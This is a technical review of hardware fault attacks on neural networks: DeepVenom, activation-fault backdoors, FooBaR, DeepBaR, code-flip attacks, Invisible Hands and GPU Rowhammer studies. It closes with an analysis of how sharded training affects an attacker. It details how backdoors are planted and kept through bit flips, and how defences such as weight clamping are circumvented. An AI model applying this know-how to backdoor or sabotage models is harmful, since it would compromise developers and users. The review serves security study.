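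Training probably did this by adjusting the other weights until the trigger no longer had its full effect, rather than by restoring each flipped weight. Only about 2,000 steps remained, and at a learning rate of 0.00002 they could move a weight by at most about 0.04. Reversing a flip that raised a weight from 0.02 to 0.08 would have taken 3,000 steps in one direction.

Later rounds counteract this erosion with few extra flips. On VGG-16, the first round used 12 of the 19 flips, and each later round needed only one or two. ViT needed more flips. Its first round reached the limit of 20 flips per round with a success rate of about 70%, and its second round used another 18. On most of the networks, the intervals between rounds grew longer as the backdoor stabilized.

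To test whether the finished backdoor would last, Cai and colleagues extended the training of two victim models, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ViT, by 50%, using clean data. The attack success rate fell by at most 1.3%. They credit the repeated attack rounds, which is plausible, but they did not report the same test for VGG-16 or ResNet-50, where the backdoor from a single round had faded most.

### What the attacker still needs

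With DeepVenom, the attacker does not need to read the victim's current weights but must still know which public model the victim started from. The attacker needs this knowledge to train suitable substitutes and to tell which exponent bits are 0.

The attacker also needs some of the victim's training data, which was 5% in the main experiments, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Cai and colleagues repeated the search with less data.

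| Share of the victim's data | Success, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Success, ViT on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.8% | 97.0% |
| 4% | 95.5% | 92.8% |
| 3% | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| 2% | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| 1% | 47.8% | 40.2% |

For both networks, 3% of the images was enough. With 1%, the attack on ResNet-18 did about as well as the trigger alone had done in the main experiment, and results for ViT varied widely between victims, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. With so few images, the attacker probably misjudges which neurons represent the target class. Earlier attacks on finished models could use synthetic images, so the data matters more when the model is still in training.

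The attacker needs no special permissions, but must run a program on the same machine as the victim and know roughly how far training has progressed. On VGG-16, starting anywhere in the first 90% of fine-tuning changed the success rate by less than two points. A later start gives training less time to undo the flips, but starting at the very end left no time for later rounds of the attack. This lowered the success rate to 87.2% on ResNet-50 and 88.2% on ResNet-18 with house numbers, and hurt the attack on ViT more.

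All the hardware attacks targeted fine-tuning on ordinary processors, with the weights in the computer's main memory. Large models train on graphics processors or similar chips, which usually have their own memory. Cai and colleagues tested two of the plans on networks fine-tuning on an NVIDIA A40 graphics card, and the success rates were within 1.4% of the earlier ones. But they changed the bits in software, so the test shows that the chosen flips also work when a different processor does the calculations, not that an attacker could cause them in the card's memory.

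The conference's reviewers praised the evaluation on real hardware but wrote that the assumptions about sharing a machine, having part of the dataset and knowing the timing "could be hard to satisfy in practice". The timing experiments partly address this concern, but the paper doesn't show how an outsider would get onto the right machine. The reviewers also noted that the evaluation covered only fine-tuning on ordinary processors, a concern that applies fully to large training runs.

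### Faster learning and clamped weights

The attacker does not control the victim's optimizer or learning rate. Cai and colleagues tested the same plans on victims with different settings, which used either Adam or SGD, a simpler optimizer. The attacker's substitute models always used Adam with a learning rate of 0.00005.

| Network and dataset | Adam, 0.00001 | Adam, 0.00002 | Adam, 0.00005 | SGD, 0.0005 | SGD, 0.001 |
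|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, GTSRB | 98.1% | 98.8% | 93.5% | 92.9% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 98.6% | 97.8% | 92.9% | 90.8% | 87.4% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 97.7% | 95.8% | 77.1% | 77.7% | 58.0% |
| ResNet-50, EuroSat | 99.5% | 99.8% | 90.9% | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 97.0% | 72.9% | 98.3% | 82.2% |

The worst result, 58.0%, is only slightly above the 53.5% that the trigger alone achieved on that network under the usual settings. The plan for this network had three rounds, so the victim trained for a long time without new flips. Cai and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between the attacker's settings and the victim's made the backdoor fade faster.

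The results with Adam suggest that the victim's learning rate matters more than whether its settings match the attacker's, since a higher rate lets clean training erode the backdoor faster. When the victim used the attacker's exact optimizer and learning rate (0.00005), all five networks had their lowest success rate with Adam. The average was 85.5%, compared with 98.7% at 0.00001.

Cai and colleagues also tested a defence that records the largest and smallest weight in each layer of the public model and clips any weight outside that range. This limits flips that multiply an already large weight by 4 or 16. The attack's success rate fell to 17.7% on VGG-16, about what the trigger alone achieved, and to 61.7% on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10.

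An attacker who expects clamping can apply the same limits to the substitutes and search again. In these tests, the success rate then recovered to about 91% on VGG-16 and 92% on ResNet-18, but the number of flips rose from 19 to 52 on VGG-16 and from 15 to 46 on ResNet-18. Clamping therefore did not stop an informed attacker, but it made the attack harder by requiring roughly three times as many flips, each of which needs a suitable memory cell.

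### Later work

As of late 2026, DeepVenom appears to have no published replication and no version for language models. Newer backdoor attacks, including ROBBIN and BridgeHammer, still target models that have finished training, although Wang and colleagues used BridgeHammer to attack the kind of shared-memory graphics processor that Cai and colleagues had only suggested as a target. *TFL* (2026), which presents a targeted bit-flip attack on a language model, describes earlier work on such models as mostly degrading their output without controlling specific answers.

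*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest later experiment on a model in training. The attack requires no knowledge of the weights and aims only to destroy accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned six compressed image classifiers for 50 passes over the data while flipping up to four bits per pass. Fine-tuning changed as many as 40.1% of the 8-bit weights, which would have ruined a plan based on exact values, but four of the networks still fell to chance accuracy in every run. The other two partly recovered between flips, but ResNet-18's average accuracy still fell from about 95% to 16.4%, and ResNet-50's from about 96% to 24.6%. Fine-tuning is therefore a weak defence against an attacker who only wants to cause damage. This attack does not try to preserve ordinary accuracy, as a backdoor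 must.

Some newer studies test whether flips chosen on one language model also work on a related one. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, chose single bits in public language models and flipped the same positions in models that other developers had built on them to answer questions about images. One selection method produced 64 candidate bits for Llama 2, each of which, flipped alone, reduced the accuracy of all three models derived from Llama 2 by at least half. For models based on Gemma 2, the same method found no such bits, and another method found only five or six. The positions can stay dangerous after further training, but this varies greatly between model families. The researchers changed the bits in software, in finished models. Some flips also made a model give the same answer to most inputs, but the researchers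 did not try to control the answer.

*PrisonBreak* (2024) likewise found that flips chosen on one finished language model worked better on another when the two shared more of their training. These results suggest that DeepVenom's principle could extend to language models. But a flip that damages a related model is much easier to find than a set of flips that plants a backdoor and survives further training.

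### Pre-training from random weights

None of the victim models in *DeepVenom* started entirely from random weights. TBT and ProFlip failed in the fine-tuning test even though only the last layer was randomly initialized, so they are likely to fail more severely in pre-training, where every layer starts from random weights.

The three exponent bits are much less useful to an attacker in this setting. They may stay the same for many steps in pre-training too, but in fine-tuning the attacker can also read them in the public model. An outsider who knows only the typical size of the weights cannot tell which weights have a 0 in the right place.

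Targeting the features would not solve the problem either, because similar features end up in different positions in models trained from different random weights. Five substitute models trained this way would differ from one another as much as from the victim. A search for flips that help in all five would probably find very few, and there would be no particular reason to expect those to work in a sixth model.

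The backdoor should also erode during pre-training, probably faster, because pre-training uses higher learning rates. The rates in Altenbernd and colleagues' runs peaked at 4 to 20 times the highest Adam setting in DeepVenom's tests. The networks and data are too different to calculate a decay rate from this, but Cai and colleagues found that even a learning rate of 0.00005 noticeably weakened the attack. Repeated rounds could in principle compensate for faster erosion, but only if the attacker can choose flips that work.

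An attacker who obtains a checkpoint from after the unstable early phase of pre-training is in a better position, because they could train substitute models from it, as DeepVenom does from a public model. They would still have to cope with the higher learning rate, find similar data and reach the right memory. Nobody appears to have tested this case.

Reinforcement learning on a public language model is closer to the conditions in which DeepVenom worked. It usually uses lower learning rates than the lowest one Cai and colleagues tested, at which all five attacks succeeded at least 97.7% of the time, so a backdoor might fade slowly. However, a language model produces text rather than choosing one of a few classes, so an attacker would need a different target from DeepVenom's. The image experiments do not show how many flips that would take.

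## Experiments that avoid choosing weight bits

In DeepVenom, the attacker still plans the flips weight by weight, which is possible only because the attacker and the victim start from the same public model. Other researchers have looked for attacks that don't change the weights, or that make the right bit much easier to find. Each of these attacks removes one requirement but adds another, and several achieve something weaker than a backdoor.

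### Letting the optimizer learn the backdoor

Besides the weights, memory holds a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates for each input. In an image classifier, a layer's activations form grids called feature maps, which record where certain patterns appear in the image. The program recalculates these maps for every image, so a flipped bit in one soon disappears.

In 2022, two years before DeepVenom, Cai, Zhang and Yao used such short-lived errors to plant a lasting backdoor (*On the Feasibility of Training-time Trojan Attacks through Hardware-based Faults in Memory*). During training, they repeatedly corrupted the feature maps of images from one chosen class in similar ways, so the model learned to associate the corruption with that class. After training, they searched for a small patch of pixels that had the same effect as the corruption and used it as the trigger.

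The attacker can do this without knowing the weights. Suppose an activation a feeds the target class's score through a weight w, and the network gives the target class a probability p. For an image of that class, the usual loss for classifiers gives

gradient of w = −(1 − p) × a

If p is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the gradient is −0.2. If a fault raises a to 8 and p stays the same, the gradient is −3.2, and the optimizer increases w. The sign of the gradient does not depend on w, so the optimizer increases w whether it is 0.02 or −0.3. The sign also does not depend on where the training program stores w or how often w has changed.

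One corrupted image changes the weights only slightly, because the optimizer limits how far a single gradient can move a weight. But when the same corruption appears with the same label in thousands of batches, it pushes the weights in the same direction each time, and the optimizer writes the result into the master weights. A search for flipped bits in the saved weights would find nothing, because the optimizer calculated every value.

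Cai, Zhang and Yao tested five classifiers pre-trained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned each for ten passes over the data and corrupted one image in every batch of 64.

| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy after attack | Change in clean accuracy, in points | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 92.9% | 0.0 | 100.0% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.8% | −0.2 | 99.9% |
| SqueezeNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | −2.8 | 100.0% |
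| VGG-13, SVHN | 94.2% | −0.2 | 100.0% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 95.1% | +0.1 | 100.0% |

When the researchers searched for a patch in an untampered network, it succeeded less than 25% of the time, so the faults account for most of the effect. In several attacks on weights, by contrast, the trigger alone produced half the effect. The researchers' attack still worked on VGG-16 when the faults affected only 10% of the batches.

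The learning rate was 0.00005, the Adam setting at which DeepVenom's backdoors faded most. Here a high learning rate may help the attacker, because the model also learns the backdoor faster. The faults continued until the end of training, so there was no clean training afterward to erode the backdoor. The paper doesn't report how long the backdoor would last if training continued without faults.

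### Repeated access at the right moments

This attack requires far more flips than DeepVenom, which targets weights and used between 11 and 49. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so ten passes in batches of 64 come to about 7,800 batches. In VGG-16, the attack flips one bit in each of 64 feature-map channels per corrupted image. Corrupting one image in every batch would therefore take about 500,000 flips over the whole run, and corrupting one in 10% of batches would take about 50,000.

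Each flip also has to happen while the feature map is in memory and still in use. Cai, Zhang and Yao measured which cells flip in several older memory modules, but they produced the faults in software. Some modules had too few cells that flip at the same position in a page. Using up to 64 different positions hardly changed the success rate, so the exact position matters little. Timing is the larger gap in the evidence. The experiment shows that a network learns from such faults, but not that Rowhammer could cause half a million of them quickly enough.

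The attacker must also corrupt images labeled with the target class. For an image of any other class, the gradient of the same weight w is +p × a, which pushes w down. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and the network has learned nothing yet, so p is 0.1 for every image. A corrupted image of the target class pushes w up in proportion to 0.9, while a corrupted image of another class pushes it down in proportion to 0.1. The other classes have nine times as many images, so if the faults hit images at random, the pushes cancel and the network learns no connection between the corruption and the target class.

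Cai, Zhang and Yao assume that the attacker knows nothing about the training data beforehand but can single out the feature maps of one label. They don't explain how an ordinary program on the same machine would recognize the label of the image the victim is processing. Training programs usually shuffle the data, so the order of the batches would not reveal the label.

The attacker also needs access to the model after training, because the faults do not directly determine the trigger. To find the trigger patch, the attacker queries the deployed model and measures its confidence in the target class. The search tries two values for each of the patch's 484 pixels and makes three passes, which takes about 2,900 queries. A service that returns only the predicted class, without a confidence score, would block this version of the search.

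A large run would dilute the faults. At the lowest rate the paper describes as successful, faults hit one image in 640. In a run spread evenly over 1,000 devices, an attacker beside one device could reach one image in 1,000. With ten classes, only a tenth of those would have the label the attacker needs, leaving one in 10,000, about a sixteenth of the tested rate. For a language model, the label is the next token, out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so the attacker would have to recognize particular pieces of text as the model processes them. No published experiment on activation faults tests either situation.

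Data poisoning works on the same principle. The attacker adds a trigger to some training examples and gives them the target label, and the optimizer learns the association. A poisoned example stays in the dataset and affects training on every pass. An activation fault has to be repeated each time, but it leaves no evidence in the data.

### Zeroed activations: FooBaR and DeepBaR

In *FooBaR*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2021) simulated a different fault for a similar purpose. Many networks pass each neuron's signal through ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. If a fault makes the processor skip a particular instruction, the output is zero regardless of the input. The researchers forced selected neurons to zero for half of the training images of one class, so the network learned to associate zero outputs from those neurons with that class.

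After training, the attacker constructs an image that silences the same neurons without any fault. For an image x, each attacked neuron with weights w and constant b has to satisfy

w · x + b ≤ 0

and a standard solver can find an image that satisfies all these conditions at once. The result looks like a noisy icon or a noisy digit. The attacker makes each image specially, so there is no fixed trigger to add to ordinary pictures.

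These networks started from random weights, and DeepVenom's method would probably fail in that case. Permutation symmetry doesn't hinder the attacker here, because the attacker can choose any neuron in a fully connected layer.

But the conditions contain w and b, so the attacker still has to read those weights, though only after training, when they have stopped changing. The smallest attack that Breier and colleagues highlight affects 25 neurons in the first layer of a digit classifier. Those neurons have about 19,600 of the network's roughly 111,000 weights, or 18%. Reading them is easy if the developer publishes the model and difficult otherwise. The attacker must also observe the training inputs to know when an image of the target class comes up.

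The success rates ranged from 60% to 100%, and overall accuracy stayed close to that of an untampered network. These figures come from tests on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, with 12 constructed images per network. In a small convolutional network, the design most image classifiers use, the attack succeeded with 8 of 12 images when the faults covered 20% of the attacked layer and with all 12 at 40%. When the faults covered 60% or more of the layer, the solver found no image that met every condition.

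The comparison with clean networks is also less convincing than it could be, because clean networks tended to classify such images as a 5 or an 8, and the convolutional test used 8 as its target. Breier and colleagues argue that clean networks give these answers with very low confidence, whereas the attacked network's confidence averaged at least 95%. However, some of the confidence figures they report for clean networks are as low as 2%, which is hard to interpret because the most likely of ten classes must have a probability of at least 10%.

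The attack loses its effect if the owner trains the network further without faults, because the weights change and the constructed images no longer silence the right neurons. An attacker who could read the new weights might construct new images, but the learned association would also fade.

Some of the same researchers extended the idea to larger networks. Martínez-Mejía, Solano and colleagues (2024), in *DeepBaR*, continued the training of three public ImageNet classifiers and zeroed an entire layer for 90% of the training images of one class. They replaced the solver with gradient descent. Starting from an ordinary photograph, the attacker adjusts the pixels to minimize

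loss = (distance of the layer's outputs from zero) + (visible difference from the original photograph)

so the altered image still looks almost the same to a person. The table gives the results for a layer near the end of each network, where the attack worked best. In early layers it never succeeded more than 14% of the time on ImageNet.

| Network | Passes over the data | Attack success rate | Success with confidence above 10% |
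|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 1 | 98.3% | 97.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 70.4% | 46.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 97.9% | 90.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1 | 3.8% | 0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 10 | 88.9% | 0% |

The text of the paper gives 82.25% for ResNet-50 after ten passes, while its summary and tables give 97.94%. On DenseNet-121, no altered image reached 10% confidence, so the 88.9% reflects target-class predictions made with very low confidence. Clean accuracy fell by at most about 1.7 points on any of the three networks.

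It is unclear how much the faults contribute to the attack's success. The attacker has the finished weights and optimizes each image against them, which can fool an untampered classifier too. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues list an attack that only alters images and succeeds more than 99% of the time on the same three networks, although it needs the training data and more queries. They define a check for whether the clean network still classifies the altered image correctly, but they report only the success rates, so the high figures are weak evidence of a backdoor.

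The paper presents skipping an instruction as easier than causing a Rowhammer flip, and cites laboratory demonstrations. The difficulty is again the number of faults. ImageNet has more than 1,200 training images per class, and a late layer of VGG-19 produces about 100,000 ReLU outputs per image. Zeroing these outputs one by one for 90% of a class would take more than 100 million skipped instructions in a single pass. All the faults in *FooBaR* and *DeepBaR* were simulated, and nobody appears to have produced them on a graphics processor during training.

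Further training can also remove what the network learned. When Martínez-Mejía and colleagues retrained an attacked VGG-19 on a mixture of about 35,000 ordinary images and 1,000 altered ones with correct labels, the attack's success rate fell to about 5%. An owner would have to suspect this kind of attack before preparing such a mixture.

### Faults in program code

The program that runs a network is also stored in memory. Unlike the weights, its instructions do not change between training steps, and many of them come from public software that an outsider can study. An attacker who flips a bit in the code could therefore avoid having to target weights that are secret and constantly changing.

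*Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents FrameFlip, which flips one bit in code that many networks share and works regardless of which model the victim runs. According to Li and colleagues, earlier attacks of this type needed tens of precisely placed faults at the same time. Defences that guard a model's weights miss the fault because it leaves the weights unchanged.

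*Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) examines 16 standalone programs that a compiler produced from neural networks, turning each network's structure into machine code. Of the Rowhammer attacks it reports, 71.1% succeeded with a single bit flip and 95.6% with three or fewer.

Both studies concern finished models that run on an ordinary processor, and both attacks only destroy accuracy. *JITterFlip* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to language models on graphics processors. Many services compile parts of a model while it runs to save time on later requests. Code on the main processor then selects a compiled version for each calculation and sends the work to the graphics processor. A fault in this code can affect the model's answers even though the attacker never touches the graphics processor's memory.

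The attacker still has to choose the right bit, but the bit is now in public code. Wang, Zhang and colleagues identified 36,861 points where the relevant code branches and ranked them by their likely effect. They tested the 20 branches most likely to corrupt the output and the 20 most likely to slow the model down. Five of the first group and ten of the second had the intended effect. Three random samples of 20 branches contained none that did either. Random flips are thus about as useless in code as in the weights of a compressed network, but an outsider can search the code without secret information.

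They tested four language models with between about 4 and 8 billion weights. Five of the ten faults that caused delays affected all four models, but only one of the five that corrupted output did. On real hardware, a single Rowhammer flip multiplied perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by between 287 and 7.2 million and turned the output into gibberish. A different flip left the answer unchanged but lengthened requests from about a second to between 76 and 107 seconds. These physical tests used a desktop computer without ECC memory. The researchers used a server with ECC memory only to assess which branches were vulnerable.

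None of these faults is a backdoor, because they affect ordinary requests, and the attacker has no trigger to activate them and no control over what the model produces. Making a code fault affect only certain inputs would take much more than reversing a branch, because the program handles all inputs the same way and the weights determine how the model responds to each one.

The experiments also cover only inference, the use of a finished model. During training, a code fault would survive every weight update because the optimizer never rewrites the program. It could corrupt each step until the machine loaded a clean copy of the code. But corruption on the scale of these tests would raise the loss sharply, and a hundredfold slowdown would be just as obvious, so engineers would probably stop the run and return to a checkpoint. The checkpoint stores the weights but not the program, so a fault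 that only causes delays would not reach the finished model. A subtler code fault could conceivably steer training in a chosen direction, but these studies offer no evidence of one.

### What "gray-box" means in practice

Several recent papers claim a gray-box attack, in which the attacker knows the victim's architecture but not its weights. If the claim holds, it matters a great deal for a model in training, because that model's weights keep changing.

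Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Hands*, describe an attack on language models that requires no knowledge of the victim's weights, gradients or data. It uses a public model with the same architecture and any public dataset. The attacker runs some text through the public model and looks for the layer that changes the spread of the activations most. Within that layer, every weight receives a score:

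score = |weight| × size of the activations it multiplies

The attacker then flips the top bit of each high-scoring weight in turn, keeps the flip that does the most damage, and repeats if necessary. Avoiding gradients halves the memory the search needs, from about 68 to 34 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights.

The score includes the weight itself, so the search does use the weights of the public copy. In the reported experiments, the victim was the same open model as the copy. The researchers chose the flips using one set of school science questions, then measured the damage on other tests, from general knowledge to predicting text. The same flips worked on all of these tests, and searches with different datasets selected largely the same weights. This is good evidence that the attacker does not need the victim's data, but the tests never changed the victim's weights, so they provide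 no evidence that the attacker can do without them.

Almalky and colleagues state that the vulnerable positions stay the same after fine-tuning, but they do not report a test on a fine-tuned victim model. The claim is plausible for some model families, such as Llama 2, but much harder to believe for a model trained from different random weights. The same layer might still be sensitive in such a model, but the important neurons would be in other positions.

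In a 4-bit version of LLaMA-2-7B, one flip raised perplexity on a standard text from 13.8 to 665 and lowered the score on a general-knowledge test from 39.5% to 23.5%, about what guessing would give. Severe damage took 12 flips in LLaMA-2-13B and 24 in a Mistral model. As with the code faults, the main goal was to destroy accuracy.

A second version steers a model towards answer C in multiple-choice questions. Two flips raised the attack's success rate on LLaMA-2-7B from 25.3% to 100%. The attacker also needs the test questions, so the paper's claim that the attack is independent of the data does not hold for this version. The steering involves no trigger, and users would soon notice a model that keeps answering C.

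*Invisible Hands* changes little for an attacker targeting a training run. A public starting model may provide useful bit positions, as it does for DeepVenom, but no one has shown that an architecture alone provides any.

### Preparing the model in advance

An attacker can also make the right bit easier to find by shaping the model so that flipping one convenient bit is enough. In *One-bit Flip is All You Need*, Dong, Qiu and colleagues (2023) assume that the attacker controls the training, for example as an employee responsible for it or a supplier who publishes a model for others to use. The attacker releases a model that behaves normally, then flips a bit after the victim deploys it.

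The attacker produces two versions of the model together, one to release and one that the released version should turn into. The training minimizes

loss = (errors of both versions on ordinary images) + (failure of either version to treat one chosen image as planned) + λ × (number of bits in which the versions differ)

where λ sets how strongly the last term counts. The released version has to classify the chosen image correctly, and the flipped version has to put it in the class the attacker wants.

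In an 8-bit ResNet-18, this reduced the number of flips at deployment to an average of 1.17, while earlier methods needed 38 to 73 on the same network. For ResNet-34 on ImageNet, the average was 1.02. The flipped ResNet-18 still differed from the untampered network by about 48 bits on average, but the attacker had made nearly all of those changes in advance through training, which requires no hammering.

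The result is narrower than a backdoor because the flipped model misclassifies one image selected beforehand, with no trigger that works on other images. When Dong and colleagues targeted four images at once, the average number of flips rose to 6.17, and clean accuracy fell to 75.6%, from 89.0% with a single image.

An insider can plant a backdoor without bit flips, but if the backdoor still needs one flip when the model is released, inspectors have nothing to find. The researchers ran a backdoor detector on 100 released models in each of eight settings. It flagged none of them, which is unsurprising because the malicious behaviour did not exist yet.

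Dong and colleagues simulated a developer downloading a prepared model and fine-tuning it with 128 ordinary images for 5,000 training steps at a learning rate of 0.1. The planned flips then worked in only 21% to 51% of cases, depending on the network and number format, compared with nearly 100% before fine-tuning. An attacker who searched the fine-tuned weights again could restore the effect with about 1 to 18 flips on average, but a supplier who has handed over the model does not have those weights. Further training therefore at least partly restores the original obstacle, even for an attacker who designed the starting model.

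### The variants compared

The table lists what each attacker must know about the victim's weights and what else the attack requires. It also gives the largest system each study tested, in software or on hardware.

| Variant | Knowledge of the weights | Other access needed | Goal | Largest system tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-map faults, Cai, Zhang and Yao | None | Repeated faults tied to one label during training; queries to the finished model | Backdoor | VGG-16, 138 million weights, fine-tuning |
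| *FooBaR* | Weights of the attacked neurons, after training | View of the training inputs; repeated faults tied to one label | Specially constructed images land in a chosen class | Small digit classifiers, trained from random weights |
| *DeepBaR* | Finished weights | Repeated faults tied to one label; the model's program code | Altered photographs land in a chosen class | VGG-19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, fine-tuning |
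| FrameFlip, Li and colleagues | None | A flip in shared program code | Loss of accuracy | Finished networks on an ordinary processor |
| *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* | Flips are in code, not weights | A flip in the compiled model's code | Loss of accuracy | 16 compiled models, finished |
| *JITterFlip* | None | A program on the victim's machine; knowledge of the public serving code | Gibberish or long delays | Language models of up to about 8 billion weights, finished |
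| *Invisible Hands* | A public copy, identical to the victim in the tests | Location of the weights in memory; test questions for the steering version | Loss of accuracy, or one preferred answer | LLaMA-2-13B, finished |
| *One-bit Flip is All You Need* | Complete | Control of training; about one flip after deployment | One chosen image misclassified | ResNet-34 and VGG-19 on ImageNet, finished |

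## Hardware tests and records of large training runs: reaching the right memory

DeepVenom attacked models whose weights were all stored in the main memory of one ordinary computer, which the attacker also used. A large training run divides the weights among thousands of accelerators, the processors that do most of the calculation, and each accelerator has its own memory. An attacker who knew which bits to flip would still have to find the accelerators that hold them, run a program there, and flip bits in a kind of memory that researchers have only begun to test.

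### Where a single weight is stored

Most large runs use some version of the sharding that Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues proposed in *ZeRO* (2019). In mixed-precision training with Adam, each weight takes 16 bytes: two for the working copy, two for its gradient, four for the master weight and eight for the optimizer's two running averages. If each device stores all of this, a model with 7.5 billion weights needs 120 gigabytes per device. Dividing everything among 64 devices reduces that to 1.9 gigabytes.

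Zhao, Gu and colleagues describe a widely used implementation in *PyTorch FSDP* (2023). The program joins the weights of a group of layers into one long list, adds padding if necessary, and cuts the list into equal shards. Counting everything from zero, the location of a master weight follows from its place in the list:

device = index ÷ shard length, rounded down

position = index − device × shard length

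distance from the start of the shard = 4 bytes × position

If a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 4-byte weights is sharded on its own over 64 devices, each shard holds 262,144 weights. The weight in row 1,000 and column 500 has the index 1,000 × 4,096 + 500 = 4,096,500, so it is on device 15, 657,360 bytes into the shard. If four devices then fail and the job restarts on the other 60, each shard grows to 279,621 weights, and the same weight is on device 14, 727,224 bytes in. The old location on device 15 now holds the weight in row 1,064 and column 511. An attacker who kept to the original plan would change the wrong weight without noticing.

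Real layouts have more levels. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, on up to 16,384 H100 accelerators. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the engineers divided the layers into 16 groups, split the matrices in each group eight ways, and sharded each of the resulting 128 pieces over 128 devices. If the division is even, each device holds about 25 million master weights, or 100 megabytes, and each master weight is on only one of the 16,384 devices. When the run used 8,192 devices, each piece had 64 shards instead of 128, so enlarging the run moved most of the weights.

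DeepSeek divided DeepSeek-V3 differently, according to its 2024 technical report. That run used 2,048 accelerators and again split the layers into 16 groups, but most of the model's weights belong to "experts", blocks that each process only some of the text. DeepSeek spread these experts over 64 devices. Both developers published their layouts only after training, and neither report lists which physical machine held which part of the model.

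During 54 days of the Llama 3 training run, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. After an interruption, engineers typically reload a checkpoint and replace any failed machine with a spare. A card's weak memory cells stay in the same place, but the scheduler may give that card a different shard after a restart.

An attacker who knows the correct position in a shard still has only a virtual address, which the driver translates into a physical location. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar found in *GPUHammer* (2025) that NVIDIA's driver does not reveal physical addresses even to privileged software. But they also found that it tends to place large blocks of memory the same way every time, so an attacker can work out the layout by experiment. They suggest randomizing the layout as a defence. For now, the driver makes the attack harder but does not reliably prevent it.

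### The odds of reaching every chosen bit

Suppose an attacker has chosen the bits without considering their location, and can reach a random share r of the devices. If k required bits are scattered independently, the probability of reaching all of them is

probability = r^k

The table uses the smallest and largest numbers of flips in DeepVenom's hardware attacks, 11 and 49.

| Share of devices reached | All 11 bits | All 49 bits |
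|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10^−22 | 10^−98 |
| 10% | 10^−11 | 10^−49 |
| 50% | 0.05% | 2 × 10^−15 |
| 90% | 31% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

Compromising one percent of the Llama 3 cluster, or 164 accelerators, would already be a serious break-in. But the attacker would need to compromise more than nine in ten devices to have a good chance of reaching 11 scattered bits.

The bits may not be scattered independently. Weights from the same layer are on a limited set of devices, and if all 11 bits were in one shard, an attacker with 1% of the devices would have a 1% chance of reaching them. A backdoor might also survive the loss of a few flips, although Yao and colleagues found that missing one can make a planned attack fail. The table therefore describes one plausible case, not an upper limit on the attacker's chance of success.

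A more serious objection is that an attacker would search only among the bits within reach, much as DeepHammer and ROBBIN do, rather than choose the bits first. One percent of a model with 405 billion weights is about 4 billion weights, hundreds of times as many as ResNet-18 has in total. Those 4 billion could well include a set that plants a backdoor, in which case the attacker would not need the other 99%.

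But that search again requires knowing the weights, including those on devices the attacker can't reach, because the gradients depend on them. Sharding therefore defeats a plan made without knowing where the weights are stored, but it protects against a restricted search mainly by making it more important to keep the weights secret. An attacker with public starting weights would still have to learn which shard each reachable device holds, and no one has published an attempt at this on a sharded model.

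### Flips in graphics memory

Until 2025, researchers had demonstrated Rowhammer on a computer's main memory but not on the separate memory of a graphics card. Workstation cards mostly use GDDR6 memory, while the accelerators in large data centres use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues tested four banks, or sections of memory, on each of three NVIDIA cards, for about 30 hours per bank. They produced eight bit flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, but none on an A100, a data-centre card with HBM2e memory, or on a laptop RTX 3080.

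They then used single bit flips to attack fully trained image classifiers with 16-bit weights. In up to 50 attempts per model, they shifted the weights in memory so that a weak cell held a different weight each time. Two of the four flips they tried hit the highest exponent bit and cut accuracy from as much as 80% to below 0.5%. The other two hit the mantissa and had almost no effect. On models with FP32 weights, the format of most master weights, none of the flips hit the highest exponent bit. With so few flips, an attacker had almost no choice of which bit to change, and the attack had no trigger.

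Three papers in 2026 extended this work. *GPUBreach* found 34 flips in six banks of an A6000. The yield was still low, but the researchers used the flips to gain control of the card's memory instead of damaging weights. Wan, Guo and colleagues did the same in *GeForge*, producing 202 flips on an A6000 and 1,171 on a consumer RTX 3060, according to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*.

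The best evidence of how common the problem is comes from *GDDRHammer* (2026), in which Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 cards. Sixteen of 17 A6000s had flips, but none of eight newer RTX 6000 Ada cards did. The vulnerable cards had between 233 and 4,051 flips per gigabyte, with an average of 1,032. When Hu and colleagues ran the *GPUHammer* method on the same 16 cards, it averaged 44 flips per gigabyte.

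In a closer comparison on one card, 347 of the 379 flips went from 0 to 1. DeepVenom needs its exponent bits to flip in this direction, so flip direction would not be a major obstacle on these cards.

The largest increase came with GPUThor, which Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) are due to present in November. It hammers the targeted rows far more intensely than the earlier attacks did. The table gives the results of all five attacks with error correction switched off. The figures per gigabyte are extrapolated from a few banks, and those for GPUBreach and GeForge come from the comparison in the *GPUThor* paper.

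| Attack | Cards with flips | Flips per gigabyte | Cards tested without flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | A100, RTX 3080 laptop |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | RTX 3080 laptop, L4 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000, RTX 3060 | 18 on the A6000 | – |
| GDDRHammer | 16 of 17 RTX A6000s | 1,032 on average | 8 RTX 6000 Ada |
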